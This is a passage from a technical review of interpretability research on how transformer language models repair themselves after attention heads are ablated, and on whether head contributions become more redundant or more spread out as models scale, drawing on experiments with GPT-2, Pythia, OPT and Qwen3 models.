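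The limits also affect the 30 per cent average, because repair from normalisation alone often exceeded the head's whole contribution. Rushing and Nanda point out that a minority of tokens where this happened could account for part of the average. They present it as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

### Which kinds of repair count as redundancy

If redundancy requires another component that can do the same job, only the first mechanism in the table qualifies:

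| Mechanism | What changes after the removal | Does another component take over the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | Other heads write more of the answer | Yes |
| Release of copy suppression | Suppression heads lower the answer's logit less | No |
| Reduced MLP erasure | Neurons lower the answer's logit less | No |
| Final normalisation | Everything that remains is scaled up | No |

A suppression head that stops suppressing is not copying names, and a smaller normalisation scale only amplifies what the rest of the model has already computed, without adding information about which name is correct. This distinction matters for capacity, because a model with no spare heads could still show three of the four kinds of repair. It may not matter to someone pruning a model, because the output is preserved either way.

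Where release or erasure occurs, the dominant heads' direct contributions were larger than their net effect before the heads were removed. A head can therefore look dominant partly because a later component cancels much of what it writes.

Measuring which heads' direct contributions rise after a removal does not separate the mechanisms either. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads this way after removing the Name Movers, the documented backups ranked near the top. But the top eight repeatedly included 10.7, the copy-suppression head, because a head's contribution also rises when it subtracts less from the answer's logit. Experimenters therefore have to check whether a head now raises that logit or only lowers it less than before.

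Normalisation is easier to rule out as an explanation. The same study repeated its ablations with the normalisation scales fixed at their values before ablation. The backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance, while the increase in other heads largely disappeared. Most of the backups' response on IOI in GPT-2 small is therefore real replacement.

This replacement is evidence against the strict claim that only the Name Movers can copy the name. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, so the replacement does not show that GPT-2 small has eight spare heads.

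### Why later heads step in

Rushing and Nanda propose that repair is a by-product of how the model normally works. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads in different layers can perform the same task, and the first to detect that it is needed performs it, leaving nothing for later heads to do. If the first head is removed, the task is still undone when the stream reaches the others, and one of them performs it instead.

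Under this hypothesis, a head can dominate the direct contribution because it acts before other heads that could do the same job. The Name Movers are mostly in layer 9 and most of the backup heads come after them, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also explains why models trained without dropout can repair themselves, since the repair doesn't require training with broken heads.

Rushing and Nanda report two experiments that support this. In one, they gave the backups the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names, so both groups seem to respond to the same cue. In the other, they added a head's own output to its input and ran the model again. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, and the drop grew with the amount they added. Other heads contributed more when given their own output, so this isn't a general rule.

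There is also evidence against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that previous-token and induction heads are not repaired in this way. Some circuits depend on a sequence of steps that a later layer cannot easily repeat in full. In one such circuit, the S-Inhibition heads act before the Name Movers.

An experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed the name-copying heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The backup heads hardly changed, although they had responded when the name-copying heads were removed from the whole model. If a backup head responded directly to the absence of that output from its input, this selective removal should have been enough to trigger it. The signal must therefore reach the backup heads at least partly through other components.

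Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative. They also warn that an ablated model may contain combinations of activations that no real text would produce. Some apparent repair could be an accident of these combinations, and they believe the normalisation effect is one such accident.

### How much the intact model conceals

Measurements of single heads in an intact model can miss a backup completely. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a construction in which the answer's logit is

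$$q + (1 - q)\,b .$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the dominant heads are present and 0 if they are missing, and $b$ is defined the same way for the backup. With the dominant heads in place, the logit is 1 whether or not the backup is present. Without them, the logit is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is missing. In the intact model, the backup contributes zero to the logit, and neither ablating it nor slightly changing its activity has any effect. A head unrelated to the task gives the same results.

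Real backups are easier to detect, but they are still hard to identify by testing heads one at a time. In the study, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup above another head only 60 per cent of the time. The best of the other single-head scores from the intact model reached 67 per cent, while the ranking that used the removal of the Name Movers reached 94 per cent.

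Relations between heads are more informative. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the Name Movers reached 93 per cent without removing any of them. Averaging direct contributions over prompts loses this information.

In GPT-2 small, the eight documented backup heads for name copying roughly tripled their direct contribution when the three Name Movers were removed, so their contribution in the intact model understates their capability by about a factor of three. After the removal they averaged 0.21 logits each, which means that a group of heads took over the work rather than one new dominant head. The true capability may be greater, because this estimate excludes unlisted backup heads and covers only the loss of three Name Movers.

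A search by Wang and colleagues also suggests that heads can contribute more than they normally do. They looked for sets of heads whose removal affected their 26-head circuit very differently from the whole model. For some sets, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were then 3.09 apart, which is 87 per cent of the model's normal logit difference. Heads outside the circuit must therefore have had a large influence after those removals. The sets usually mixed heads of several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not work out what the outside heads were doing.

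The threefold figure may not hold for other tasks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed Name Movers, S-Inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, and tested whether growth in a head's importance predicts how much it contributes to the repair. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

Removing induction heads has different effects in different models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated three sets of heads in several models: five leading induction heads, the rest of a larger group containing them, and the whole group. In four of the models, the damage from the two partial removals added up to more than the damage from removing the whole group. This is the opposite of what happened with the Name Movers and their backups. It suggests that the two parts depend on each other, so losing either one disables much of the same behavior.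 By contrast, the study describes GPT-2 medium and large as extreme cases of compensation.

The measurements on ordinary text do not give a comparable figure, because Rushing and Nanda's averages combine replacement by other heads, reduced erasure and changes in normalisation, all of which vary widely from token to token. To estimate how much other heads could contribute on such text, one would have to hold the normalisation scale fixed and count only the heads that begin to promote the correct token.

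## Whether contributions spread out as models grow

The four explanations make different predictions about larger models:

| Explanation | Prediction as models grow |
|---|---|
| Too few heads to allow duplicates | More heads do the same job, and more backup heads respond when some are missing |
| So few heads that functions are smeared over several | Each function needs fewer heads, each head's job becomes cleaner, and the leading heads supply a larger share |
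| Training gives no reason to keep spare heads | No trend, with a few heads dominating at every size |
| Architecture and training history | The pattern follows the number of heads and the sharing of keys and values, whatever the number of parameters |

The Pythia models suit this test because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. They use standard attention, so they can't show the effect of sharing keys and values. But they help separate the effect of head count from that of parameter count, because Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, a third as many as Pythia-410M.

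### Removing half a logit from six models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* studied six Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. It removed heads that help retrieve the correct name on the IOI task, measured how much of the resulting loss reached the output, and traced the rest to its sources.

Let $m$ be the logit difference between the correct name and the other name. Let $a_i$ be the direct contribution of component $i$ to $m$, always calculated with the normalisation scale of the clean run. The study divides the heads and MLP layers into the removed heads $T$, the copy-suppression heads $C$ and all others $O$. With $\Delta$ for the change after the removal, it defines

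$$D = -\sum_{i \in T} \Delta a_i, \qquad R = \sum_{i \in C} \Delta a_i, \qquad B = \sum_{i \in O} \Delta a_i .$$

These are the deficit $D$, the release of copy suppression $R$ and the backup response $B$. The last is a net figure, so a component that now helps less cancels one that helps more. With $N$ for the effect of the final normalisation, the changes give $\Delta m = -D + R + B + N$. The harm at the output is $H = -\Delta m$, so

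$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

If nothing reacted to the removal, the harm would equal the deficit.

Removing the same number of heads from each model would damage some models more than others, because the ten retrieval heads with the largest contributions together supply between about 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model. The experimenters therefore removed increasing numbers of heads from each model and interpolated to the point where the deficit was 0.5 logits. At that point, Pythia-410M regained about 0.55 logits, so it favored the correct name slightly more than before the removal. Pythia-12B was still about 0.38 logits short.

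The totals for ten heads also show roughly how concentrated the contributions are. The six intact models have logit differences between 3.95 and 5.05, so ten heads supply at least a quarter of the difference in every model. In the 12B model, ten heads make up 0.7 per cent of its heads and supply at least 30 per cent of the difference. Negative contributions from other heads can inflate these shares, because the difference is a net sum, but the shares suggest that a small minority of heads still matters a great deal at the largest size.

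### Less suppression in larger models

Much of the difference between the smallest and largest models comes from copy suppression. In the intact models, the suppression heads lower the logit difference by 25 per cent of its final value at 410M, but by only about 5 per cent, or 0.2 logits, at 12B. There is therefore less suppression to release at 12B, where nearly 90 per cent of the deficit remained after release, compared with 27 per cent at 410M.

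The study counts two suppression heads in every model, whether it has 128 heads or 1,440. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, the 5 per cent figure would be too low and some of the release would appear under $B$ instead of $R$, but the total harm would stay the same.

Smaller models may need more suppression because their earlier layers favor the correct name too strongly. The study looked for this overshoot by using the logit lens to measure the logit difference after each layer. In the four smaller models, the average logit difference rose above its final value partway through and then fell. In the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, it was highest at the output. The study hypothesizes that larger models need less correction to form the answer.

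The hypothesis has some support from training. In four of the models, suppression broadly rose and fell with the size of this overshoot across checkpoints, though the experimenters did not manipulate either quantity. The overshoot also depends on the choice of comparison. When the experimenters compared the correct name's logit with the average for all other tokens, the difference peaked at the final layer in all six models.

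In a second family, OPT, the share of the deficit left after release also rose with size across four models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The experimenters also damaged heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits. The share of the resulting deficit that reached the output rose from 0.55 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.91 in the largest, with some variation in between, and from 0.41 to 0.98 in OPT.

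### How much other heads replace

Suppression heads that relax are not duplicates, so the prediction about duplicates depends on what the other heads do. A separate experiment measured this. The experimenters chose the heads to remove on one set of prompts, aiming for a deficit of about 0.86 logits, and then tested the same removals on 2,000 new prompts. All figures except the last column are in logits:

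| Model | Deficit $D$ | Release $R$ | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation $N$ | Harm $H$ | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 46% |
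| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 32% |

The backup response $B$ is the sum of the columns for other heads and MLP layers. The study divides the response of other heads by the deficit that remains after release. This ratio falls from about 80 per cent at 410M to about 9 per cent at 12B.

Across the full series, replacement by other heads looks more like a sharp drop between 1.4B and 2.8B than a steady decline. At 410M, release had already covered most of the deficit, so the 80 per cent amounts to only 0.17 logits. Replacement was by far the largest at 1B and 1.4B, where release was close to zero and the other heads made up the whole loss or more. It then fell to less than 0.1 logits at 2.8B and stayed there.

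Larger models can have backup heads even when the net response is small. For each model, the experimenters found the smallest group of heads that supplied 90 per cent of the positive response, then repeated the removal while holding this group at its normal output. This added 0.15, 0.10, 0.38, 0.84, 0.11 and 0.30 logits of harm, from the smallest model to the largest. The 12B model's other heads had a net gain of only 0.07 logits, but its backup heads prevented 0.30 logits of harm.

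Opposing changes could explain the gap. If the backup heads add 0.30 logits and other heads contribute 0.23 less, the net gain is 0.07. The study raises this possibility but does not test it. Later layers' outputs also change when the backups stay fixed, so the extra harm may differ from the backups' own contribution.

In Pythia-1B, a single backup head supplied 90 per cent of the positive response, and the other heads together gained 1.1 logits. Yet holding the backup head fixed did only 0.10 logits of harm. When the experimenters held the suppression heads fixed as well, the harm rose to 0.82 logits, slightly more than the deficit. The suppression heads probably suppress less when the backup head cannot respond, so either one can protect the answer.

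### Number of heads or number of parameters

The study also counted retrieval heads and backup heads at each size. Dividing by each model's total number of heads gives fairly steady shares:

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Total heads | Head width | Retrieval heads | Backup heads (90% of positive response) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 24 × 16 | 384 | 64 | 98 (26%) | 9 (2.3%) |
| 1B | 16 × 8 | 128 | 256 | 27 (21%) | 1 (0.8%) |
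| 1.4B | 24 × 16 | 384 | 128 | 105 (27%) | 14 (3.6%) |
| 2.8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 80 | 283 (28%) | 19 (1.9%) |
| 6.9B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 128 | 266 (26%) | 32 (3.1%) |
| 12B | 36 × 40 | 1,440 | 128 | 389 (27%) | 34 (2.4%) |

From 410M to 12B, the number of backup heads grows about as fast as the total number of heads, by a factor of 3.8 compared with 3.75. Between 1B and 12B, the number of backup heads rises from 1 to 34, but this is weak evidence of greater redundancy because the 12B model has eleven times as many heads and the 1B model has the fewest backup heads.

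Pythia-1B also shows that the number of retrieval heads tracks the total number of heads more closely than the number of parameters. It has over twice as many parameters as the 410M model but fewer than a third as many retrieval heads. Its heads are four times as wide, so each can move more information. This may be why a single backup head was enough, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

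The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers and heads but different widths, and the share of the deficit repaired hardly changes between them, from 108 to 104 per cent. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also differ in width but not in layers or heads, and the share falls from 46 to 32 per cent. The largest drop, from 104 to 46 per cent, comes between 1.4B and 2.8B, where the number of heads rises from 384 to 1,024. Repair therefore seems to depend on the number of heads at least as much as on the number of parameters, and models with more heads repair less.

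Six models are too few to establish this, especially because depth also increases from 24 to 32 layers between 1.4B and 2.8B. The wider models in the two pairs may also reach similar totals in different ways. In the 410M model, most of the repair comes from suppression heads, while in the 1.4B model almost all of it comes from other heads.

### Whether circuits grow with the model

Other studies measure the size of a circuit, a part of the model that can perform a task when the experimenter disrupts everything else. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored each connection between components by using gradients to estimate how much corrupting it would hurt performance on the task, then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections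 that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

The number of heads and MLP layers in these circuits rose with model size on all four tasks. The correlation was 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for completing a span of years with a later year, and 0.6 for choosing between "he" and "she". This appears to support the prediction that larger models use more heads for the same task.

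But larger Pythia models also have more heads. Across the six Pythia sizes in this range, the total number of heads correlates at about 0.90 with the number of parameters, so the size of a circuit that always used the same fraction of heads would show about the same correlation. With only six models, a correlation must also exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and three of the four correlations fall short.

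The averages are also rough because Tigges and colleagues included every training checkpoint, though they say circuits from early checkpoints are generally not meaningful. They found little change in the kinds of heads involved. By their measure, name-moving and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70 per cent of IOI performance in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In the circuits Tigges and colleagues studied, copy-suppression heads help by lowering the wrong name's logit, whereas in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* they work against the correct name. This may be because Tigges and colleagues analysed only heads whose removal lowered the logit difference, which excludes any head that works against the answer on balance.

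Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) check this with a simpler task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They removed connections one by one as long as the model's predictions stayed close to the full model's. Their percentages imply circuits of about 410 connections in Pythia-70M, 1,400 in 160M, 3,500 in 410M, 900 in 1B and 2,300 in 1.4B.

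Pythia-1B has six times as many parameters as Pythia-160M but a smaller circuit. It also has fewer heads and fewer possible connections, so circuit size again seems to follow the number of available parts. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 80,581 possible connections, and the difference between their circuits may come from the cutoff. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a different cutoff for each model, and moving it one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.

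They also repeated the search on the same kind of words. Two searches shared about 80 per cent of their combined connections in Pythia-70M but only 39 per cent in Pythia-1.4B, yet circuits with different connections worked about equally well. Larger models may therefore have more interchangeable routes for the same computation, a form of redundancy that counting the heads in a single circuit would miss. Part of the drop in overlap could also come from the search having more nearly equivalent connections to choose from.

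### Three to eleven induction heads

Counts of induction heads appear to show a different pattern. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) counted a head as part of the circuit if its selectivity was at least 50, meaning that it gave the right position at least 50 times the attention it would if it spread its attention evenly. This gives 11 induction heads in Pythia-410M, 3 each in Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, and 4 in OLMoE. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model has 3 to 6, depending on the threshold.

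Xu concludes that the circuit stays small and grows more slowly than the number of heads. The models don't test this well, because their head counts only range from 128 to 384. The model with the most heads also has the most induction heads. Induction heads make up 2.9 per cent of all heads in Pythia-410M and 2.3 per cent in Pythia-1B, so a fixed share would fit these two models about as well as a fixed number.

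The threshold also affects the count within a single model. In Pythia-1B, 3 heads have a selectivity of at least 50, 6 have at least 30 and 11 have at least 10. Removing the 3 strongest eliminated 94 per cent of the model's correct predictions on induction prompts, and removing all 11 eliminated the rest. A circuit that accounts for the whole effect is therefore almost four times as large as one that accounts for 94 per cent of it.

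Accuracy was low in these experiments even before any heads were removed, because the prompts were long sequences of random tokens. Pythia-1B got only 4 per cent right. When Xu removed random sets of heads as a control for removing the 11, accuracy ranged from under 1 per cent to 36 per cent, depending on the set. The exact number of heads that must be removed to reach zero accuracy is therefore uncertain.

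Comparing the 124M and 410M models suggests that contributions spread out somewhat as models grow. The larger model has more induction heads, but its most selective head has a ratio of 203, compared with 681 in the smaller model. Xu interprets this as the same function distributed over more heads. The models also differ in training data and architecture, so size may not be the reason.

Xu also reports that 17 to 19 per cent of heads have identifiable specialised functions in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters. These shares are similar partly because of the method. Xu examined only the top 30 heads in the models with 144 heads and the top 80 in the model with 384, so the share could not exceed 21 per cent in any of them. A different procedure gave about 18 per cent in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but 26 per cent in Pythia-1B and 5 per cent in OLMo 1B.

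### Direct contributions in models of 8 to 32 billion parameters

Most of these counts depend on attention patterns or total effects, but *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks heads by direct contribution, in much larger models. Its test hides a relevant statement in a long text and asks a question whose answer requires understanding that statement. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris.

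Each head's score is its contribution to the answer's logit from the hidden statement, minus its contribution from an equally long stretch of the rest of the text. The subtraction removes heads that raise the answer's logit no matter where they attend. The experimenters tested the ranking by replacing the leading heads' queries with average ones, which disrupts where each head attends. This replacement can be applied to one query head at a time, even in models whose heads share keys and values.

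Disrupting the top 5 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.321, and disrupting the top 50 lowered it to zero. Across the six models, disrupting 50 heads brought the score close to zero in all but Qwen3-32B, where it fell to 0.077. Fifty heads are about 4 per cent of the 1,152 in Qwen3-8B and about 1 per cent of the 4,096 in Qwen3-32B. Retrieval at these sizes therefore still depends on a small minority of heads, although disrupting the top five lowered the 8B model's score by only a fifth.

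The result concerns the heads' combined effect, so the size of each head's contribution could still mislead. When the researchers compared their ranking with one based on inserting heads' outputs from another run, the two shared only 2 of their top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B. Disrupting heads with large contributions to the answer from outside the hidden statement also left the score near its normal level, so a large direct contribution was not enough to make a head important for this task.

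### Why the counts disagree

These studies define terms such as "retrieval head" and "circuit" differently. The 27 to 389 retrieval heads in the Pythia models were selected mostly by where they attend. On each IOI prompt, a head gets half a point if its strongest attention from the last position falls on the correct name and the model's top prediction is that name. It gets another half point if its strongest attention from the second "John" falls on the first. A head qualifies if its average score is at least 0.1.

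A head that always links the two mentions of "John" therefore scores at least 0.5, even if it contributes nothing directly to the logits at the last position. If 27 per cent of a model's heads pass this test, its direct contribution is not necessarily spread over that many heads. Xu's threshold is far stricter, and circuit searches include heads that affect the output only through other heads.

An invented example shows how the choice of definition can reverse the apparent trend. In both models, three heads contribute 1 logit each and about a quarter of all heads contribute 0.02 each:

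| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Total heads | 100 | 400 |
| Heads contributing 1 logit | 3 | 3 |
| Heads contributing 0.02 logits | 25 | 100 |
| Heads above 0.5 logits | 3 | 3 |
| Share of heads above 0.01 logits | 28% | 26% |
| Heads needed for 80% of the total | 3 | 53 |
| Rank-1 share | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A strict threshold selects the same three heads in both models, as we might expect if spare heads gave no advantage in training. A loose threshold selects a steady share of the heads. The number of heads needed to account for 80 per cent of the direct contribution rises from 3 to 53, which on its own would suggest that the function is spread widely in the larger model. All these results can hold at once, so finding a small induction circuit doesn't contradict finding that the circuit for IOI grows.

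### The predictions against the evidence

The evidence gives limited support to the prediction that larger models have more duplicate and backup heads. Larger models do have more heads that respond to damage, and larger circuits, but both increase roughly in line with the total number of heads. On IOI, the models with over a thousand heads recover worst, whereas they should recover best if a shortage of heads were the only thing preventing backups. Active duplicates could still be more common in larger models, because the repair experiments mainly detect heads that change their contribution after damage.

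There is some evidence that heads are cleaner in larger models, as the smearing explanation predicts, but not that fewer heads perform each function. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. These heads behaved more consistently in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-14M when a word's position or part of speech changed. The study suggests that one reason may be that the larger model has 16 times as many heads. Lower standing suppression also means that less of what the Pythia models write is cancelled later. But the larger models do not have fewer retrieval heads, and induction looks more widely spread in Pythia-410M than in the 124M-parameter GPT-2.

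The lack of a reward for spare heads fits the finding that small groups of heads remain important, from ten heads in the Pythia models to fifty in the Qwen3 models. It also fits the steady shares of retrieval and backup heads, if "no trend" refers to shares. It doesn't explain why repair falls so much between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The architectural explanation is best at predicting counts, because Pythia-1B resembles a small model in its number of heads, retrieval heads and circuit connections. None of these comparisons varies only the sharing of keys and values.

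Most of the evidence on repair comes from one task with 30 sentence templates. The study tested one trained model of each size, so its reported uncertainty covers variation between prompts but not between training runs. Across ten versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seeds, the leading head's share of the effect on subject-verb agreement ranged from 32 to 88 per cent, so differences between single models of different sizes could be partly due to chance.

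The Pythia series also changes head count, head width and depth together. Baherwani and colleagues varied head count and head width separately in small synthetic tasks. With head width fixed at 4, 8 or 16, adding heads consistently lowered the final loss. With the number of heads fixed, wider heads also lowered it on the task where heads had to store information about a rule. Repeating this experiment with language models, and measuring each head's direct contribution as well as the loss, would show which of the two changes affects how the direct contribution is divided among heads.
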